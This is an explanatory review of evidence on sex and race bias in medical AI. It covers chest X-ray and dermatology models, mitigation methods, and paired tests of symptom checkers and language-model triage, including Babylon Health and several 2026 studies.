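With a cut-off of 50 for everyone, the model misses a larger share of sick women than of sick men, even though it misses fewer women in total. These shares are calculated only from people who are sick, so even a large dataset can give an uncertain answer. This dataset has 2,000 people, but only 300 are sick, and the 95% confidence interval for the 10-percentage-point gap between women and men runs from about 0 to 20 points.

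Another measure favours women. Of the 710 men the model classifies as healthy, 4.2% are sick, compared with 3.0% of the 835 women. A healthy result is therefore more reliable for women. Fairness measures usually conflict in this way when base rates differ. For triage, where the model determines whose X-ray a doctor reads first, the missed-case rate is normally more important, because a sick person classified as healthy has to wait longer.

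Researchers can also compare missed diagnoses in models that don't use images. In 2022 Straw and Wu found that models predicting liver disease from blood tests missed the disease in more women than men. This result also came from a research dataset.

### Chest X-rays with "no finding"

The best-known study of missed cases in medical images is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained and tested models on 707,626 X-rays in three public datasets from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda. All three datasets included sex and age, but only the Boston one included race and insurance type.

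The models predicted several diseases and a "no finding" label, which means none of the listed diseases was present. If a model predicted "no finding" for a patient whose record listed a disease, the researchers counted it as a missed diagnosis. They used one cut-off for all patients in each dataset.

In the Boston data, the model missed a larger share of sick women than of sick men. It also had higher miss rates for Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes. Rates tended to be higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Black women. In the Stanford data, rates were also higher for women and younger people.

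In the Bethesda data, however, the highest rates of missed diagnoses were among men and people over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the dataset may have had too few of the oldest patients for a reliable estimate. The hospital also admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying. The higher rate among men makes it less likely that something about women's X-rays always makes disease harder to detect.

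Groups with more missed cases generally had fewer false alarms, like the women in the invented example. The researchers conclude that the models erred towards classifying patients in these groups as healthy, rather than making more errors of every kind. As in the example, "no finding" was more often correct for women than for men.

### Does the gap come from the model or the data?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that the experiment cannot show whether the models are unfair, because differences in the data could produce the same pattern. They do not claim that the models are fair.

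One such difference is how common disease is. In the Stanford data, 9% of X-rays of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% for those under 40. A model that can recognise age from an X-ray may use this difference. Suppose a certain appearance is five times as common in healthy people's X-rays as in sick people's. This appearance raises the chance of "no finding" from 9% to 33% for the older women, and from 21% to 57% for the younger women. With a cut-off of 50%, the model labels only the younger women healthy, and so misses those among them who are sick.

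The model in this example is perfectly calibrated but still misses more young patients. The corresponding figures for white women are 7% and 15%, so differences in how common disease is could also contribute to the racial gap. If Black patients in a dataset are younger on average, a comparison by race will also partly measure the effect of age. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a related objection in the same journal, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

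The diagnoses are another problem, because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports. When researchers checked such software against radiologists' own labels, it scored as low as 0.76 for "no finding" on a common measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The Stanford dataset also marks some diseases as "uncertain" (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*). Seyyed-Kalantari and her co-authors counted these as absent, so a patient whose only finding was possible pneumonia would have counted as healthy.

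A model is even harder to judge if doctors missed more disease in one group. Suppose 100 Black patients are sick, but doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. A model that copies the doctors will miss those 20, yet its missed-case rate, measured against the doctors' records, will be zero. A model that correctly identifies all 100 will also have a measured rate of zero, but 20 of its correct answers will count as false alarms, so the worse model will look better.

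Seyyed-Kalantari and her co-authors had acknowledged in their original paper that the labels might contain doctors' biases. They also argued that rates of missed cases should be equal across groups even if disease is less common in one of them. If a model calls a sick Black patient healthy because fewer people in her group are sick, she is at a disadvantage.

Bernhardt and colleagues are right that the study can't establish why the gaps arose, and errors in the labels make the size of the gaps uncertain. But if the recorded diagnoses are broadly right, using one cut-off for triage would delay treatment for a larger share of sick people in some groups than in others, whatever the cause. The study is therefore better evidence of a risk in using these models than of prejudice learned from doctors.

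### Recognising race in an X-ray

Gichoya and co-authors showed in a 2022 study that image models can often identify a patient's race even when it isn't included in the input. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* summarises an earlier version of the study, by Banerjee and others. The models recognised race in several types of medical image, including images from outside the original data source. Differences in age or tissue density didn't explain the result. The models could still recognise race after the researchers had degraded the images so badly that experts couldn't tell they were medical images.

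In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues compared a model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays. They measured how well each could recognise a patient's demographic group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.92 for women, 0.94 for people aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex but were barely better than chance on race. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers trained an extra component to read these traits from it, while the radiologists had no practice.

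A model's ability to recognise race doesn't show that race causes its errors. For example, a model may learn to recognise body shape because it helps to locate the lungs, and body shape may also carry information about sex or race, even if that information has no effect on the diagnosis. To show a causal effect, researchers would need to change how much information about race the model can detect without changing the signs of disease, and then check whether it misses diagnoses in different patients.

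MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes research into whether models use traits such as age and race as "demographic shortcuts". Using a trait isn't always a mistake, since some diseases are more common in older people. But doctors can't easily notice when a model relies on race, because they can't see race in an X-ray.

### A model as accurate as radiologists

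Yang and colleagues mainly studied CheXzero, a vision-language model, which learns to connect pictures with text. Its developers trained it on the Boston X-rays and their reports, without separate disease labels. To check for pneumonia, it calculates whether an X-ray better matches the sentence "The patient has pneumonia" or "The patient has no pneumonia". Training without separate labels avoids errors made by labelling software, but the model can still learn doctors' mistakes from the reports.

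The researchers tested the model on 666 Stanford X-rays that radiologists had labelled by hand. For three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, it was about as accurate as three other radiologists or better. But its missed-case rates varied more by sex, age and race than theirs did.

This comparison partly answers the objection to the 2021 study, because the model and the radiologists read the same X-rays. If some groups had diseases that were harder to see, the radiologists should have had trouble with them too. The labels were also better. But the researchers averaged the three radiologists' results, which would reduce the chance variation in their gaps. The paper also reports P values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, far smaller than 666 X-rays could plausibly support. They probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as new evidence.

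On a larger Spanish dataset, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The gap between people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48. The most extreme figures are less informative. The age gap was 100 points for breathing tubes inserted through the neck, but only 163 X-rays in the test set showed one, so each age group may have had very few.

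Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on disease labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on Boston X-rays that weren't in its training data, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on data from other hospitals. A hospital therefore can't assume that the fairest model at another hospital will be the fairest for its own patients, or that a developer's fix for unfairness will work for them.

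### What is known about products on sale

All these results come from research models and datasets. There is little published evidence on whether the products hospitals can buy miss more cases in some groups. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found 545 studies testing 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 gave both the results and the number of patients for groups defined by sex, age, race or ethnicity, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group.

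A high overall detection rate can hide a large gap between groups. Lunit Insight CXR, a product that reads chest X-rays, found 84% of cases on average across 27 studies. At that rate, it would miss 16 of 100 sick patients. If 47 of the 100 were women and all 16 missed patients were among them, it would find only 31 of the 47 women, or 66%. Walston and colleagues present this as the lowest possible figure for women, not as an estimate of the actual one. The possible range is even wider for a smaller group. A product could find 86% of all cases and still miss every sick person in a group that made up 14% of the sick patients.

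Many studies are also too small to check for a gap afterwards. Walston and her co-authors estimate that researchers need at least 139 people of each sex with tuberculosis to compare men and women in a test of software that detects the disease. If one person in ten has it, that means testing about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Walston's team judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may have been too small.

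Walston and colleagues point out that regulatory approval in the United States or Europe shows that a product works for its intended use, not that it works equally well for every group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined products approved in Japan and found that none had published results by age, sex or ethnicity.

Two other reviews from 2026 have a wider scope. Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, report that several American studies found lower accuracy or more missed cases for minority patients. But the 27 studies they reviewed include other reviews and research on emergency department waiting times, so the total is a poor measure of how common the problem is in imaging products. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, found gaps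 of 6 to 28 percentage points in the share of cases that models detected in the Boston and Stanford X-rays, but did not average them because the studies had defined the gaps differently.

### Skin disease on darker skin

The cause seems easier to guess for skin photographs, because the same disease can look different on light and dark skin and most training images show light skin. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* reports that dark skin is significantly underrepresented in the large public collections that most models rely on. Researchers often can't measure this imbalance properly because images lack skin-type labels. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, only 2.1% of the images in one assessment had such a label. White patients can be affected too, since a model trained mainly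 on East Asian patients did poorly on white Americans.

In 2022 Daneshjou and co-authors tested dermatology models on photographs chosen to include a range of skin tones. Laboratory tests had confirmed the diagnoses, so doctors' mistakes are less likely to distort this comparison than those in the X-ray studies. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and that further training on selected images reduced the gap. If the patients with darker skin had more of the uncommon diseases, part of the gap could come from the disease mix, so a fair comparison would look at the same diseases across skin tones.

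The later paper *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled 18 studies and also found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. Accuracy was substantially lower in community clinics and on smartphone pictures than in specialist settings. Alluhaibi cites a pooled analysis in which models scored 0.89 on lighter skin and 0.82 on darker skin. Guessing would again score 0.5.

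Most of these studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Alluhaibi notes that the scale's inventor didn't intend it as a general measure of skin tone, and other researchers have questioned how consistently people apply it. Small tests also make the results less certain. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested phone apps on 102 images from the collection that Daneshjou's team used. If half of such a set showed dark skin, even a gap of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

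### When help for doctors widens the gap

Doctors also diagnose skin diseases less accurately on darker skin. In an experiment by Groh and co-authors (2024), dermatologists correctly identified about 38% of diseases in images of lighter skin and 34% in images of darker skin, according to The Decoder's *Doctors benefit from AI help, but gaps in diagnosing skin diseases*. General practitioners were less accurate overall but had a similar gap.

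Suggestions from an AI model made both groups of doctors more accurate, but widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin among general practitioners. Suppose general practitioners correctly diagnose 20% of cases on light skin and 16% on dark skin, and AI help raises these figures to 32% and 24%. The gap doubles from 4 percentage points to 8, even though patients with dark skin also benefit. Removing the AI would narrow the gap, but it would make diagnosis less accurate for everyone.

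The experiment matters because hospitals will often use AI to advise doctors, and testing the model alone can't show how doctors will respond to its advice. But the doctors in the experiment judged only images. In a clinic they could also ask about symptoms, feel the skin or take a sample, any of which might reduce the gap.

### More data, separate cut-offs or retraining

Collecting more images is the most direct fix when a model was trained on images of too few people from a group. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed a method that uses a small sample to estimate how much data a model needs to learn from each group. Under this method, researchers collect equal numbers of images from each group if combining the groups makes learning no harder. If one group's images are more varied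 and so harder to learn from, they collect extra images from that group alone.

In tests on research X-rays, this reduced the gaps in accuracy by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. It also did better than balancing the training data or adjusting the finished model's scores. For Black patients on Medicaid, it almost eliminated the bias in how often a positive diagnosis was wrong, but it reduced the bias in missed-case rates by only a third. A developer who reported only the first of these two results would make it look as if the bias was almost gone.

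Real images of rare diseases on dark skin are hard to find, so some developers make artificial ones. heise online's *DFKI project* describes one such effort in Germany. Alluhaibi cites evidence that image generators can also show too little dark skin or produce medically unreliable pictures, so dermatologists would need to check the results. If images are labelled with the wrong diagnoses, Bernhardt and colleagues think re-labelling them is the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one.

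Setting separate cut-offs is quicker because it doesn't require retraining the model. In the invented example, lowering the cut-off for women from 50 to 40 finds 10 more sick women but flags another 72 healthy ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and on how much harm a false alarm does. Seyyed-Kalantari and her colleagues object that the right cut-off is hard to estimate for small groups, that the number of cut-offs multiplies when a hospital combines sex, age and race, and that the hospital must decide which racial group each patient belongs to. Separate cut-offs by age avoid this last problem, and doctors already consider age in many diagnoses.

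Retraining changes how a model reads images. AuntMinnieEurope, a trade publication, describes a study that retrained a pneumonia model to reduce a gap between men and women. The researchers used one public dataset, which they had balanced so that half the patients had pneumonia. Pneumonia is usually less common among real patients, so a larger share of the model's alarms would be false. Suppose a model finds 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. If half the patients have pneumonia, 82% of its alarms are correct. If 5% have it, only 19% are correct, and the rest may lead to unnecessary scans and antibiotics.

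A simpler alternative is to give a vision-language model information about the patient. Yang and colleagues added details such as sex or race to the sentences that CheXzero compares with an X-ray. This narrowed the gaps for cloudy areas in the lungs and for "no finding", but not for pneumonia.

A hospital should therefore test any repair on its own patients and keep testing it, but only 7 of the 87 publications in Alluhaibi's review describe checking for gaps after a model is in use. The main obstacle is that a hospital doesn't automatically learn which patients its model missed. To find them, radiologists would have to read a random sample of the X-rays that the model called healthy. If 3% of those patients were sick, as with the women in the invented example, they would have to read about 3,300 X-rays to find 100 missed cases.

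## Testing symptom checkers and chatbots by changing only the patient's sex or race

Researchers can run paired tests on systems that give medical advice in words by changing only "man" to "woman" in a written description of symptoms and comparing the answers. They can't change only the patient's sex in an X-ray. The systems suited to these tests include symptom checkers, which suggest possible diagnoses and how soon to see a doctor, and general chatbots that people use in the same way. Researchers have also run paired tests on chatbots that judge loan applications.

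For a convincing result, the tester should write a realistic case and change only the word that gives the patient's sex or race. The tester should enter each version many times, because a chatbot's answers can vary from run to run and a single difference may be chance. Clinicians should also decide what advice the patient ought to get, because otherwise nobody can tell whether one patient got too little care or the other too much. Few published tests meet all of these conditions.

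### Babylon's advice to two smokers

In 2019 The Times reported on the symptom checker of Babylon Health, a British company whose online doctors' service worked with the National Health Service. Sharkey's *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised* describes the newspaper's example of a 60-year-old female smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. The app told her that a panic attack or inflammation was probably causing her symptoms, and that she should contact her doctor within six hours if they lasted. It told a 60-year-old male smoker with the same symptoms to go to an emergency department because he might be having a heart attack.

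Babylon replied that the checker was not a diagnostic tool and was "not designed to highlight an unlikely and worst-case scenario." Babylon added on its blog that the app calculated probabilities from data on how common diseases are, according to the forum post *Following from several other posts about gender bias, I offer this*. The post also refers to a comparison in which a woman of 59 has the same risk as a man of 44.

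That comparison suggests testing the app with the same symptoms in a 45-year-old male smoker. If it sends him to hospital, the woman's lower risk can't explain why it didn't send her. If it tells him to wait too, its advice is at least consistent, but dangerously risky for both patients.

Later tests suggest that the app also failed men. In early 2020, David Watkins, a cancer doctor and long-standing critic of Babylon, demonstrated the app on BBC television using the case of an older male smoker with chest pain. According to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*, the app suggested an inflamed stomach or a complication of sickle cell disease, and a visit to his doctor within six hours. Medical Brief describes another test, in which the patient was a 66-year-old obese male smoker with sudden chest pain and heavy sweating. The app's answer was that nine in ten people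 with similar symptoms were likely to be having a panic attack, and it did not mention a heart attack. The original pair shows that the app gave a man and a woman different answers in one case, but not that women generally got worse advice.

Babylon said that only 100 of Watkins's 2,400 tests had raised concerns, and that millions of real uses had produced no report of harm. Watkins was looking for failures, so his tests can't show how often the app errs in ordinary use. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because someone who has a heart attack at home after reading about panic attacks may never connect it with the app, or may die before reporting it.

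### When disease frequency is a good defence

A hypothetical example shows how much Babylon's defence can justify. Suppose 100 people in each group report the same chest pain, and "something else" covers many conditions, each uncommon.

| | Heart attack | Panic attack | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 60 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Women aged 60 | 12 | 35 | 53 |
| Men aged 25 | 3 | 45 | 52 |
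| Women aged 25 | 1 | 55 | 44 |

At 60, the most likely diagnosis is a heart attack for a man and a panic attack for a woman. An app that lists the most likely conditions first should give them different lists.

Urgency also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that keeping a person with a heart attack at home does 49 times as much harm as sending a healthy person to hospital. If $p$ is the chance of a heart attack, the app should send the person when

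$$49p > 1-p$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 2%. The chance is 30% for the older man and 12% for the older woman, so both should go, even though her most likely diagnosis is a panic attack. At 25, the man's 3% is above the cut-off and the woman's 1% is below it. If those figures are right, the difference in frequency does justify different advice.

Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, likewise argue that symptom checkers should recommend urgent care based on a person's absolute risk, not on how women's risk compares with men's. They add that data on these risks are often poor, because medical trials have included too few women and most studies of symptoms cover people who went to hospital, who may differ a lot from app users. A developer therefore needs unusually good data to rely on a small difference in risk between the sexes near the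 cut-off for urgent care.

### One headache and three chatbots

In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models a description of a patient who had had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. The seven versions of the description differed only in the patient's stated age and sex, and one left the sex out. Wong gave each version to each model 30 times, for a total of 630 trials. The models had to choose between the emergency department, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

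| Share sent to the emergency department | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Men aged 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Women aged 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Men aged 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Women aged 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Men aged 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At 25, chance can't plausibly explain the gaps for Claude and GPT. Gemini's gap is less certain because it comes from only seven referrals, all for men. Its P value is 0.011, though the paper's abstract gives a value below 0.001 for all three models. GPT's smaller gap at 38 could be chance.

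Wong attributes the gaps to the diagnoses the models suggested. The models often suggested idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, mainly during the childbearing years, and doctors usually treat it through outpatient appointments. For young men, the models were more likely to suggest a tumour or other mass, which calls for an emergency scan. The gap disappeared at 65, when the condition is rare in women too. The models rated the symptoms as similarly severe for everyone, so the lower urgency for women seems to come from the diagnosis rather than from discounting their symptoms.

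This explanation fits much, but not all, of the data. Claude gave the same diagnosis to 87% of women aged 38 but sent all of the women that age to the emergency department. Gemini mentioned a mass in its diagnosis for 87% of women aged 25 but sent none of the women that age. GPT mentioned a mass for only a third of men aged 25 but sent two-thirds. Wong recommends that developers separate the decision about urgency from the diagnosis, which would also be a good test of the explanation. If the gap remained when the models judged urgency without naming a disease, something else about the word "woman" would have to be causing it.

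Wong considers the lower urgency a mistake whichever diagnosis is right, because untreated pressure around the brain can permanently damage sight. A tumour may well be less likely in a young woman with these symptoms, but waiting is still unsafe if the likelier disease is also dangerous.

No clinicians supplied a reference answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models sent too few women or too many men to the emergency department. Many of the women's "doctor appointment" answers also urged a prompt or urgent assessment, so the three options may exaggerate the difference. If the emergency department was the right answer, Gemini gave the worst advice for 25-year-olds despite having the smallest gap, because it sent none of the women and only 23% of the men there.

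The study's biggest limitation is that Wong tested only one set of symptoms. Thirty repeats of the same headache case can't show how a model would respond to chest pain or a broken wrist. Wong also chose smaller, cheaper models, reasoning that companies are most likely to build them into medical apps, but larger models may behave differently.

### Telling an effect of sex from chance

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of short descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department, changing the patient's sex and an invented first name within each pair. Five models then assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for someone who needs resuscitation to 5 for someone who can wait.

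They also ran the test with the name, age and sex removed. The two descriptions in a pair should then have been identical, so any difference between the answers came from chance.

| Model | Level changed with sex and name | Level changed with both removed, and age | Women given less urgency, for each man |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
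| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews treat a changed answer in more than 5% of pairs as a sign that a model responds to sex. The middle column casts doubt on that rule, because three of the models changed their answers about as often, or more often, when no sex was given.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, since random changes should favour men and women equally. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man as less urgent in about 3.8%. With the personal details removed, the two rates were equal. DeepSeek therefore very likely treats women as less urgent, and Gemini does so to a lesser extent. GPT and Mistral showed no clear preference, and Nemotron rated the man as less urgent slightly more often.

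The results also depend on how the tester signals the patient's sex. When Young and Matthews changed only the word for the patient's sex and kept the name the same, DeepSeek still favoured men, but Gemini no longer favoured either sex.

Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged, at 2.12. Removing the demographic details worked better for DeepSeek but lowered its agreement with the hospital's own triage levels, probably in part because a patient's age is useful medical information.

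In March 2026, Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered four cases into the publicly available symptom checkers Ada, Isabel and Docus as "John" and "Jane", both in their forties. The differences they found went in both directions. For chest pressure spreading down the left arm, Isabel ranked a heart attack first for John and third for Jane. For jaw ache, back pain and fatigue without chest pain, it ranked a heart attack first for Jane and third for John. For those same symptoms, Docus rated the risk of a serious heart problem as high for John and moderate for Jane. John's report included the explanation that such unusual symptoms occur "especially in males", while Jane's had "especially in women", so the explanations don't reliably show how Docus reached its ratings. Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each version once, always with John first, and regard the results as ideas to test rather than proof of bias.

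### More urgent care for Black patients

Tests that change the patient's race have more often found differences opposite to what people expect. In 2025 Omar and co-authors gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Clinical guidelines did not support these differences.

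In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) changed only the patient's stated race in 120 cases from the same Boston records. Each of five models gave the Black and white versions different urgency levels in 6% to 11% of trials. When the levels differed, the Black patient got the more urgent one too often for chance to explain. The split was narrowest for Phi-4, which rated the Black patient more urgent in 63 trials and the white patient more urgent in 26, and widest for Llama, at 99 and 11.

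Some hospitals may have several AI agents discuss a case before deciding, hoping the agents will correct one another's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested teams of five copies of the same model, arranged in four ways. All 20 combinations of model and arrangement still gave Black patients more urgent care on average. The gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. The larger figure is equivalent to moving seven patients in every hundred up one level.

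Discussion among the agents couldn't correct the gap, because each agent received only one version of the patient and neither version looked wrong by itself. Removing race from the information used for the final decision barely helped, since the agents' earlier recommendations already reflected it. Asking every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Wang and colleagues prefer giving each agent a description of the patient with a different race, but leaving race out from the start eliminated the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. That seems the better first step unless other details in the record reveal the patient's race.

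Wang and colleagues warn that moving a patient up the queue delays somebody else and can lead to harm from unnecessary tests and admissions. But their models tended to underestimate urgency overall, so the higher urgency they gave Black patients was sometimes closer to the level the hospital had recorded, and in those cases the white patient got the worse advice.

### Why the directions differ

Because some diseases are more common in one sex, a symptom checker or chatbot can rate women's cases as less urgent than men's for one set of symptoms and more urgent for another. A study that tests a single headache case may therefore find a very large gap between the sexes, while a study of thousands of varied cases may find a small gap or none.

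That doesn't explain the results for race as well, because the models raised the urgency for Black patients across many kinds of cases. The models may have learned from medical writing that Black patients are often sicker or that doctors undertreat them, or developers may have overcorrected when training them to avoid discrimination. Both explanations are speculative. Researchers could test the second by comparing versions of a model from before and after that training.

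### What counts as the right answer

*Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* describes a test from 2023 with 19 cases that earlier researchers had written so that sex, race and income would not affect the proper care. In one case, a chatbot suggested heart disease for Black men, white men and white women, but not for Hispanic men or for Black or Hispanic women. Such a difference is an error whichever answer is right, unless it arose by chance. Chance is a possible explanation here because the researchers kept only the chatbot's first answer to each version.

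Like Wang's team, Young and Matthews instead compared the models' urgency levels with those the hospital had recorded. Those records may be unfair, like the doctors' diagnoses in the X-ray studies. Young and Matthews cite research on matched cases in which African American patients got less urgent levels than white patients and waited longer. If the same was true in Boston, the extra urgency the models assigned to Black patients could partly correct an error in the hospital's levels.

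Researchers in France used this weakness to study the records. They trained a language model to imitate the triage decisions recorded at a hospital in Bordeaux, then changed the patients' sex. According to *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), the model's answers differed consistently between men and women. The researchers caution that before drawing conclusions about bedside care, they would need either data on what happened to the patients or a reassessment by clinicians who had not seen the original decisions.

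Patients' actual outcomes are the best standard for judging a tool's answers, when they are known. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues used records from two emergency departments, in California and Massachusetts, to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three language models which patient in each pair was more likely to get worse. The models did well above chance until the researchers added details that can carry a stigma. When a record mentioned frequent emergency visits or past psychiatric emergencies, the models were more likely to give low priority to patients who later deteriorated.

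The researchers knew which patients deteriorated, so they could identify these answers as mistakes and not merely differences. The study's evidence on the effect of wording is less clear, because one comparison replaced "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with a description of someone who had injected heroin that day, which changes the medical facts as well as the tone. The findings could still matter for race or sex if staff record such details more often for one group.

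### From written cases to real patients

A paired test keeps the symptoms the same, but women and men with the same disease can have different symptoms. Wallace, Chan and colleagues entered the details of 100 real heart attack patients into eight symptom checkers (*Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, 2024). The seven that gave advice on urgency recommended urgent care for an average of 85% of the men and 76% of the women, a difference that could be due to chance. Among patients with unusual symptoms, the figures were 61% and 34%.

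Only five women had unusual symptoms, so the 34% is very uncertain. But the study shows that a test that changes only the patient's sex can miss unfairness. A checker that fails to recognise jaw ache and fatigue as signs of a heart attack in either sex will pass this kind of paired test, but it will still miss more women than men if women have those symptoms more often.

A chatbot can also treat patients equally and still give them bad advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a 2026 test of OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 cases written by clinicians. The chatbot recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Race and sex had no significant effect, though the test was too small to rule out an important one. When the description included friends or family playing down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases often changed, mostly towards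 less urgent care. If people dismiss women's pain more readily than men's, women could get worse advice even from a chatbot that ignores the patient's stated sex.

Written cases also leave out much of what happens in a hospital. Young and Matthews point out that a triage nurse can see how a patient looks, breathes and walks, and may overrule a model's suggestion. Someone using an app at home has nobody to do that, but may ignore the app or describe the symptoms differently from how a clinician would.

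There is little direct evidence of how advice like Babylon's affects patients. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and found that the evidence on equity consisted of projections rather than observed effects on patients. To measure the harm, researchers would need to follow up people who reported chest pain to an app, find out which of them were having a heart attack, and compare what share of those women and those men the app had told to wait.
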